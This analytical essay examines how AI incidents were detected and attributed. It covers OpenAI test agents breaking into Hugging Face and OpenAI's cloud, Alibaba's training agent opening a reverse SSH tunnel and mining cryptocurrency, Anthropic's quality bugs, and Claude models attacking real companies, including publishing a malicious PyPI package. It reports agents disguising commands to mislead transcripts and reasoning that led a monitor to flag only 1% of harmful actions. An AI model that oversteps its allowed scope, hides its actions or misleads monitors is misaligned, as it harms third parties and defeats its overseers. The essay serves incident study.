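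OpenAI does not explain why its staff acted differently. The evidence was more serious, since agents were now moving through the company's cloud systems, and Hugging Face's disclosure three days earlier may have made people more wary of test agents. The company did not yet see a link between the two incidents. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for their messages. Containment inside OpenAI was well under way before anyone there knew about the damage outside. Similarly, Hugging Face discovered who had caused the intrusion a week after it ended.

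### July 20: the credentials match

The investigation led to Hugging Face through a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Responders found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file stored publicly on that company's platform. They traced the file to a single account that agents had been using for external storage. The files preserved from the account included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

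Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the intrusion. It also reported that its investigation had found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. At most about 36 hours had passed since the alert on July 19.

Willison tells the story as one of replaced credentials, which is accurate enough for an anecdote. OpenAI's report describes a more gradual recognition, in which the credentials raised the possibility that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and the account and hostname further supported the connection. The report's caution is justified because the first two matches could have had other explanations.

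- Hugging Face had begun a broad precautionary replacement of secrets, so a credential could have been on its list without an intruder having used it. Some of the Hugging Face credentials that agents used were also exposed on the public internet, where anyone could have found them. OpenAI does not say whether the two that matched were of this kind.
- The Organization 1 account belonged to an ordinary user whose login details had leaked. Another intruder could have found the same details, opened the account and copied whatever OpenAI's agents had stored there.
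- The hostname belonged to a server in OpenAI's own research environment. An unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use it and probably no way of knowing it.

The hostname is therefore the strongest of the three matches, and the other two make a coincidence even less likely. An unrelated attacker would have had to take the same credentials, use the same outside account and leave traces of OpenAI's server.

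Similar behaviour alone could not identify OpenAI as the source of the intrusion, because capable agents given similar tasks are likely to behave alike whoever runs them. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 groups in the world could run a large swarm of hacking agents, and that half of them would leave the sort of traces that Hugging Face described on July 16. The description would narrow the candidates to 100 and make OpenAI only twice as likely a culprit as before. That is enough reason to check, but not enough to conclude that OpenAI was responsible. A hostname that only one of the 200 groups uses would identify that group.

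Until July 20 the two companies held different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had taken. At some point its records also contained a hostname and an account name, though OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face noticed them or whether an outsider could tell whose server the hostname referred to. Hugging Face had no access to the test, the message board or the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had all of these and would have recognised its own server's name immediately, but it did not know what was in Hugging Face's logs. It could in principle have made the link alone by reading the board, but in practice it needed Hugging Face's answer.

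OpenAI and Hugging Face had already been in touch on July 17, and exchanging hostnames that day might have shown three days sooner that they were investigating the same intrusion. This is easier to see in hindsight, and Hugging Face had good reasons not to share investigative details with every customer who had the same worry, since there were many of them and it was in the middle of a criminal complaint. An earlier match would not have protected Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended on July 13. It would more likely have helped OpenAI, which might have stopped its evaluations before agents broke into its cloud systems on July 19.

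In a public statement on July 21, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, OpenAI wrote that "we now know" a combination of its models had driven the incident. Its technical report says only that, as of July 20, the activity was likely related.

### What METR and Redwood did not examine

Wijk and colleagues did not assess any of these decisions. Their study period ended on July 13, before the contacts of July 17 to 20. Almost all the transcripts they reviewed date from July 7 or later, which explains why press accounts disagree about when the study period began. The study also excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies, and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

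The researchers had substantial access within their scope, including to unredacted transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the researchers state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

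The researchers also found that agents had tried to disguise their actions by making a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, this had worked in small ways. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the researchers and the monitors were using different records, but neither document establishes whether they were.

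The account of OpenAI's response, like that of the earlier weeks, therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which had hired CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. Even Hugging Face's July 20 answers, on which the match depends, come from OpenAI's account.

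## Causes found by joining records: Alibaba's training agent and Claude's 2025 quality decline

OpenAI's link to the break-in at Hugging Face rested largely on a hostname that appeared in both companies' records. An organisation can also match records from its own systems, as two companies had done earlier. Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud-computing company, found that an apparent network security fault was the behaviour of an AI agent, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced an apparent general decline in quality to three separate bugs.

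### Firewall alerts from Alibaba's training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with Alibaba, mainly describes an open-source agent called ROME and the software the team built to train it. It covers the incident in two paragraphs of a section on training data. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent made each attempt, or episode, in a sandbox.

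The team had no warning from its training measurements. Early one morning, it met urgently because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team at first treated this as "a conventional security incident", such as misconfigured controls on outbound traffic or a break-in from outside. Both guesses were reasonable, because each sandbox had its own network rules, so one wrong rule could have let traffic out, and intruders often mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers.

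Then the violations came back intermittently across several runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team presents this as the turning point but does not explain why. They probably reasoned that a wrong network rule should let traffic out whenever ordinary work produces some, and that the problem should end when somebody corrects the rule. An intruder on the servers would have no particular reason to stop when one training run ended and start again during another. If violations kept returning with new runs, something in the runs might be causing them.

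The recurrence made the first explanation less likely but did not rule it out. A wrong rule might have applied to only some sandboxes, and malicious software hidden in the template for new sandboxes would have come back with each run. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with system measurements and training episode records. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and executed code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the calls that led to the traffic.

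In the case the team found most striking, the agent set up a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection that a machine inside a network opens to an outside machine, which can then send commands back through it. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop this. The agent had also diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining.

The guess about outbound controls may still have been partly right. The agent's behaviour explains why the traffic began, but a loose network rule might explain how it got out, since an agent cannot open a tunnel to an outside address if the rules prevent it. A team that stopped investigating after finding such a rule would have fixed a real fault without discovering that its agent had started the traffic.

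It probably helped that the alert reached people who had the training records. By comparison, OpenAI's incident leaders handled the Artifactory outage of July 2026 without understanding why the agents' messages mattered.

### What a timestamp match can establish

To match timestamps, investigators list what was running on the affected machine when each alert fired and look for an activity that keeps appearing. They first need to check that the clocks agree, since a clock a few minutes off can make an alert seem to come before its cause.

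A match is also weak evidence if the activity is going on nearly all the time. Suppose a server produces ten alerts that are independent of one another and have nothing to do with the agents whose code it executes. If the server executes agents' code 10% of the time, the chance that all ten alerts fall within those periods is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If it executes agents' code 90% of the time, the chance is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

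Alibaba's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so some agent was probably executing code at almost any moment. To show a connection, the traffic therefore had to match a particular server or episode. The team reports a match with "specific episodes", but not how many alerts there were, what share of them matched, or how many similar episodes passed without an alert.

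The logs are therefore stronger evidence than the timing. If an agent issues the command that opens a tunnel and the firewall records that tunnel, the link between them hardly depends on how often agents run code. That link makes an ordinary outside intruder an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear why the agent did it. The team says the task prompts did not ask for tunnelling or mining and the tasks did not require either. But an agent also reads the files it works on, which can contain hidden instructions, and the team built its coding tasks from more than 20,000 public software repositories. The team knew of this danger, since it later planted malicious files in test tasks to train safer behaviour, but its account of the investigation does not mention checking the original tasks for such files.

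The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* goes further, explaining the mining as a way to earn a higher reward, but it also says the trigger is unclear. The team's account includes no reward figures to support this explanation, and it isn't obvious how mining coins would earn points on a coding task.

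There is some doubt about which model was responsible. Press accounts name ROME, but the two paragraphs refer only to "the agent". Those paragraphs appear in the section on producing training data, for which the team also used other models, including Claude and a large Qwen model from Alibaba. However, the team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning and matched the traffic with reinforcement-learning records, which fits ROME better. If another model was responsible, ROME's training could not have been the cause.

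The recognition delay is unknown because the team gives no dates for the first alerts, the recurrences or the match, and publishes none of the underlying logs. Live Science reports that the paper appeared online on December 31, 2025, so the team had found its explanation by then, but the search could have taken two days or several months. The story reached a wider public only in March 2026. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) are both dated March 7. Using that as the date of the event would give an error of at least 66 days. Neither the research team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' request for comment, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked the account.

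### Three bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic wrote in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on September 17, that the first reports were difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. This is plausible, because people frequently complain about language models and, as Willison (2025) points out in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, complaints that a model has declined often turn out to be unfounded. The base rate, meaning how often a given cause lies behind alerts of a given kind, favoured not acting on the reports.

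Ordinary monitoring is also poorly suited to this sort of problem. It counts errors and outages, so it records nothing unusual when a server responds with a bad answer. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and Wen, 2025) identifies the quality of generated content as a challenge that sets these services apart from traditional cloud services.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and had not gone away. It eventually found three bugs.

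The first bug began on August 5, when some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming version with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

The second came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or fragments of words) that didn't belong in the answer. Someone asking a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the reply, and programmers might get code with obvious syntax errors.

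The third bug had been hidden by a workaround for an earlier one. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks at random from the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most likely token occasionally disappeared from the list. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed the mismatch itself and removed the workaround. This exposed the third bug, in which a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

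| Bug | Dates on Anthropic's own platform | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 until a fix on September 4, fully rolled out by September 16 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour on August 31 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to 28 for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; August 25 to September 2 for Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
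| Wrong choice of tokens | August 25 or 26 until September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The postmortem gives both August 25 and August 26 as the start of the third bug. Anthropic could not reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

### Conflicting reports and insensitive tests

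The share of requests affected is a poor guide to what users experienced. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the routing bug was active had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Many of them may have received only one poor answer. But the routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. One programmer could therefore repeatedly get poor answers while a colleague using the same model for the same kind of work noticed nothing.

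For customers who reached Claude through other companies, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect either service. When users compared their experiences online, many who said that Claude was working normally would have been right.

Anthropic's usual safeguards were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and initial releases to small groups. The company says its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may notice and correct it, and will then pass a test that scores only the finished program.

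The misrouting was probably also hard to detect because it lowered test scores too little to stand out from chance. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test has 500 questions, Claude normally answers 80% of them correctly, and a misrouted request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, which is a real figure, the expected score falls by 0.16 points, whereas chance alone can easily move it by a point or two. Even at 16%, also a real figure, the score falls by only 3.2 points, which someone might still attribute to chance. The example also assumes that test requests were routed in the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one, which suggests that its earlier tests did not reliably do so.

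Engineers also had trouble examining individual failures. Anthropic's privacy controls limit their access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Whether the third bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

### One cause, then several

In its first public explanation, a notice that Willison quotes, Anthropic attributed degraded answers from Opus 4.1 to a single cause, a rollout of its inference stack (the software that runs the model) between August 25 and 28. It had reversed the rollout for Opus 4.1 and was doing the same for Opus 4. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a third-party copy of the notice, dates it August 29 and shows it marked "minor".

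The models and dates match the corrupted-output bug, so the explanation seems to have been correct but incomplete. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output until September 2, and the routing bug was about to get much worse. Negative reports spiked on August 29, the day after the trouble with Opus 4.1 had supposedly ended. As with the recurring alerts at Alibaba, the signals continued after a first explanation had been given. Anthropic admits that it did not immediately connect the spike with that day's load-balancing change, which looked like routine maintenance.

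On September 9, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, that it had found and resolved "two separate issues", the routing bug and the token-selection bug. It added Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12. The postmortem five days later was the first of these statements to cover all three bugs.

Meanwhile, users had been matching the decline to other events themselves. I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post of September 9, noted that the decline overlapped with new usage limits for Claude Code, which took effect on August 28. The writer suspected that Anthropic had either rushed out the limits and then scrambled to repair the damage, or reduced quality on purpose to manage demand.

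The dates do fit to within a day, but they fit the load-balancing change of August 29 at least as well, and dates alone are not enough to distinguish two causes that began so close together. The symptoms are more helpful, because a company trying to save computing power would have no reason to put Thai words into English answers. The blogger also asked Anthropic to publish its change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times, which was a good request because those records could separate the explanations. The postmortem included many of the dates and some of the percentages, but outsiders still cannot check them against the logs.

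Going by the published dates, engineers could have sorted the complaints into fairly distinct groups by model, platform and date. Of the three bugs, only the token-selection bug could have caused a bad answer from Haiku 3.5, only the routing bug could have caused one from Sonnet 4 on Amazon's service, and only the misconfiguration could have corrupted text from Opus 4.1. All three could overlap only in Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own platform, from about August 26 to September 2. These details are lost when posts saying that Claude has got worse are pooled together. Anthropic writes that it lacked a clear way to connect online reports with each of its recent changes, and that users' specific examples helped it isolate the bugs.

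Researchers who study such posts face the same problem. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, found that complaints about declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1. It links these complaints to one Opus 4.1 bug, which it dates to August 28 to 31, three days later than Anthropic does. It also found that new usage limits annoyed users, so some of the complaints that seemed to be about quality may have come from anger about the limits.

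Joining records could show that Alibaba's alerts had one cause and the complaints about Claude had several. Network probing and mining traffic look like different security problems, but both occurred when the agent was running code. The complaints about Claude looked alike but involved different models, services and weeks. In both cases, checking where the signals were absent helps test a suspected cause. If an agent caused the traffic, the alerts should have stopped when no agent was running code. If a single bug caused Claude's decline, there should have been no complaints about models and services that the bug could not reach.

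This makes recognition delay harder to measure, because the measurement assumes that the signals belong together. For Claude, it makes more sense to time each bug separately. The routing bug got its first fix 30 days after it was introduced, the corrupted-output bug after eight days and the token-selection bug after nine or ten. Anthropic does not give the dates when its engineers understood each bug.

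The three bugs may not explain every complaint. Anthropic states that the problems users reported "were due to infrastructure bugs alone", but the dates in its postmortem don't fully support this. For most of August, the only known bug affected a small share of requests to one model. On September 9 the company was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1, although the postmortem lists no fault in that model after August 28. Some of those complaints may have reflected the normal variation that Anthropic first suspected.

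### Claude Code in spring 2026

A similar decline followed about half a year later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traces the complaints to three separate changes. On March 4, 2026, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made Claude discard its earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which made Claude worse at programming.

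Each change affected different users at different times, and together they again looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first its internal use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the March 26 bug from staff, and finding its cause took more than a week. Engineers found the effect of the April instruction by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

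The improvements Anthropic promised in 2025 did not prevent this, though they may have narrowed the search. The company says it could immediately confirm that the systems serving the model, where all three 2025 bugs had been, were unaffected. The March 4 change was a deliberate choice rather than a bug. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium reasoning was slightly less intelligent but much faster, and the company explained the change inside the product. Users who suspected in 2026 that Anthropic had traded some quality for something else were right about one of the three changes.

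## Intrusions found months later: Anthropic's evaluations, public data sites and the Medicare portal

In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations, and the first two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. By contrast, users complained when Claude's answers got worse in 2025.

The intrusions happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for AI developers, supplied the environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. As in OpenAI's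 ExploitGym tests, the models ran without the usual cyber filters.

| Model | Date | What it did to real systems | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | April 2026 or later | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and, in one run, deleted an account | In the run with the deletion, the company's system stopped responding |
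| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | Published a malicious software package and entered a security vendor's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | June 2026 | Broke into an unrelated company's system while looking for its target | It recognised a real company |

In the Mythos 5 run, a document in the fictional scenario told employees to install a Python package that did not exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the fictional company to install it. Registering on PyPI required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so the model looked for money to buy a number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real machines installed the package, all probably belonging to security vendors that routinely scan new software.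 One of these scanners leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the vendor's database.

PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in less than an hour. This contained the incident without anyone recognizing it, since deleting a harmful package did not require knowing that a model in a test had written it.

Other signals were less obvious. Opus 4.7 found user accounts such as "ctf@example.com" during its attack on the company with the similar name. Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created these accounts. Such an account would have looked like a junk registration to the company's staff.

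### A search that took one day

Anthropic began reviewing its own test transcripts on Thursday, July 23, 2026, because OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that Thursday and had identified three incidents by Friday. It notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on Monday, July 27, then published its account on July 30.

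The earliest of these three incidents happened in April, so they went unrecognised for up to about three months. The evidence was in transcripts that Anthropic already had, and finding the incidents took a day. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections before the tests, monitored the runs as they happened and read the transcripts more thoroughly.

It is less clear whether anyone had noticed something odd earlier. In August, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before July 23, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In a second letter, dated September 2, he complained that the company had not answered. Anthropic had already written that neither company knew of the misconfiguration before the week of July 23. Somebody could still have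 seen the traffic and taken it for part of a hacking exercise, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with a port sweep on June 27.

Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later, it disclosed a fourth.

### What the first search missed

The first review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that had internet access. Anthropic found the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the organisation that had also studied OpenAI's agents. The missed transcripts included the January intrusion.

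The omission shows a general weakness of retrospective review. Investigators keep a search manageable by starting where they think the problem could have occurred. But Anthropic was looking for test environments whose internet access it had been wrong about, so its beliefs about which environments had access were a poor guide to where to look.

The January run reached the internet by the same route that the internal research model used in June. If someone had read the January transcript at the time, they could have had that route closed about five months before the June intrusion, and might have prevented it.

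Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Anthropic reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

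Finding the four known incidents again is a sensible check, but four is a small number. A search with an independent 70% chance of catching each incident would find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The four also involved the same test supplier and the same kind of task, so the check is weak evidence that the search would find a different kind of incident. A harmful act that never involved the internet might not have passed the first filter. The result also doesn't rule out less severe cases.

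Raftari concludes that a clean review is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its transcripts were complete and its search was sensitive enough to detect intrusions. The second search used much more complete transcripts. Outsiders cannot yet judge its sensitivity, although Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from beyond the incident dates and permission to interview employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that the report on Anthropic that METR published on November 5, 2026, was separate from its investigation of the intrusions.

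### From an operational failure to biased reasoning

On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic said that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and had, "arguably reasonably", assumed the real internet was part of it.

The explanation had some merit, because hacking tests often contain realistic details and a convincing website would not by itself have shown Claude that it had left the exercise. But the same post included facts that fit the explanation badly. All four Opus 4.7 runs recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued its way back to believing that the internet was simulated, partly because the system clock showed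 the year 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

Anthropic changed its explanation in two steps. On August 31, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The full reassessment followed on September 9, 41 days after the first account. Anthropic judged that the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, by persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

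A series of experiments changed how the incident was interpreted. In one, Anthropic took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from its tools during the incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of cases. It could therefore recognise the evidence but hardly ever did so during the task.

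In a second kind of experiment, researchers edit what a model sees at a chosen point in a transcript and restart it from there. If the original explanation was right, and Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often. Researchers added such evidence at the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

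The model's beliefs still mattered somewhat. When the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The experiments show that Mythos 5 needed far more evidence to stop than to continue, but they don't show that it knew it was doing harm. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Attempts to read its internal state found hints of unexpressed doubts, but the company considers those methods inconclusive.

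Momentum may be part of the explanation. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder that only the named systems were in scope came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part, so "the model thought it was in a simulation" was never a good description of this incident, even in July. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. The model acted against the company in 67% of runs with the record and 69% without it. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

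The reassessment also undercut the most reassuring part of the first account. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its most recent model, the internal research model, had stopped on its own once it recognised a real company. When researchers restarted that model from the same point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but the original stop seems to have been at least partly luck, and a single transcript was weak evidence of how the model generally behaves.

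That model was much more likely to stop when its instructions allowed it to. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, which made the task impossible. When the instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every run within four turns of discovering the problem. The early version of Opus 4.6 did try to give up in January, after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried seven more times during the run.

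### Replicating the behaviour

To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The rates for two newer models were 31% (Opus 5) and 33% (Mythos 5.1).

These rates do not predict how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all the figures. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was fake, which it was. The difference between the models is more informative than the rates, because every model faced the same kind of scenario, but Anthropic still has reservations about using the results to rank models precisely.

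Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the original incidents. An AI monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July, when they accepted the model's account of its situation as the explanation for its behaviour.

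What models write can still help monitors. With the internal research model, the monitor would have flagged the incident only because the model noticed and described the harm it had caused. Reading the reasoning helped in one incident and misled the monitor in another, so it seems safer to run the check both with and without the reasoning. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour, though it built them after the incidents.

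### How a real misconfiguration can hide a second cause

Each intrusion needed both an open route to the internet and a model that would use it against strangers. An investigator who asks what would have prevented the incident will usually find the route first, because it is a specific setting that somebody can inspect and correct, and closing it would have prevented the intrusion.

Once engineers seal the environment, the intrusions stop whether or not anything is wrong with the model. The repair therefore seems to confirm the explanation, even though it cannot rule out a problem with the model. Alibaba's researchers would have run the same risk if they had corrected the network rule they first suspected.

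A better test keeps the route open and changes the model, as Anthropic's replication did with eight models. The share of runs with severe harm ranged from 12% for Sonnet 5 to 82% for Mythos 5. If the open route alone explained the harm, these rates should have been roughly equal across models.

In another case, a wrong network setting could not explain the agents' behaviour, because the evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran these evaluations between July 25 and 28, 2026. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that agents built on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These included inventing identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

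Anthropic traced part of the second cause to a training decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible. Weak evidence suggested that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so the company released that one. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it has found no single root cause. Sealing the test environments would not have led anyone to reconsider the decision.

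The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the incidents are a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, rather than four independent model failures, because one partner built all the tests. The shared supplier is good evidence about how the models got onto the internet, but much weaker evidence about why they attacked what they found there. Fixing the environments first was still right, since it protects third parties immediately and retraining a model takes longer. Closing the investigation at that point would have been a mistake, and Anthropic's first account came fairly close to doing so.

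### Google and Meta

Google's Gemini also accessed the systems of three real organisations in May 2026, during a test by Irregular that was unintentionally connected to the internet. According to Raftari, who relies on reports by Reuters and the Guardian, the model guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the other two. In the password case, a fictional target again shared its name with a real company. The Next Web also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, and notes that it had earlier summarised the summer's events as three breaches at three labs with one vendor.

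Google stated that Gemini stopped in all three instances, but only after gaining access. Google has published no technical report that others could use to judge how reliable the stops were, so the apparent advantage over Anthropic's record is uncertain. The 5.5% figure for Anthropic's research model is also a reason for caution about any single stop.

The public learned of the Gemini incidents only in September. Google had reportedly not disclosed them because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. Damage is a defensible standard for deciding whether to alarm the public but a poor one for recognising a pattern, because a harmless intrusion can reveal the same open route as a damaging one. Irregular describes a notification about the Gemini case in late July, around the time Anthropic contacted it about Anthropic's own incidents. The timing suggests that one developer's search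 may have helped uncover another's problem, though the published accounts don't establish this.

As a supplier to several developers, Irregular was probably best placed to connect the cases earlier. Each developer could see only its own tests. But Irregular would first have had to recognise at least one intrusion, and Anthropic states that it did not know about the misconfiguration affecting Claude until July.

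### Signals spread over many victims

Anthropic could eventually reconstruct its incidents because it had stored long transcripts of what its models did and wrote. An outsider has only the traces an agent leaves elsewhere. In a 2026 study, Cable and colleagues at Transluce, an independent research laboratory, tried to reconstruct such activity from public scan records. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the study's main finding was that agents with ordinary data-retrieval tasks began probing public data providers for vulnerabilities when normal retrieval failed. The study reportedly dates the probes of three providers to between May 25 and June 21, and the first similar activity to March 6.

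A single provider would have had little reason to suspect an AI developer's agent. Public websites constantly receive automated requests that test for weaknesses, and most come from ordinary scanners or would-be intruders, so providers usually just block the address. Comparing several providers makes it easier to see whether the same kind of visitor asks each site for data, fails to get it and only then looks for a way in. If so, its main aim is probably to get the data rather than to break in.

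Attribution is harder, because a record of requests rarely shows who was behind them. In introducing the study, Lemieux and Abouzeid attribute the probes to agents but do not name a developer. Firmly linking the probes to one company would require a clue as distinctive as the hostname in the Hugging Face case, or confirmation from the company's own logs. The reported dates overlap with the wave of agents' edits on the German site DseWiki in June, but this is weak evidence of a common source because many agents were active that summer.

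An OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, 2026. OpenAI reportedly discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on September 10. If these dates are right, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find the access, depending on the day in August, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. By comparison, Anthropic began notifying its first three victims three days after identifying the incidents.

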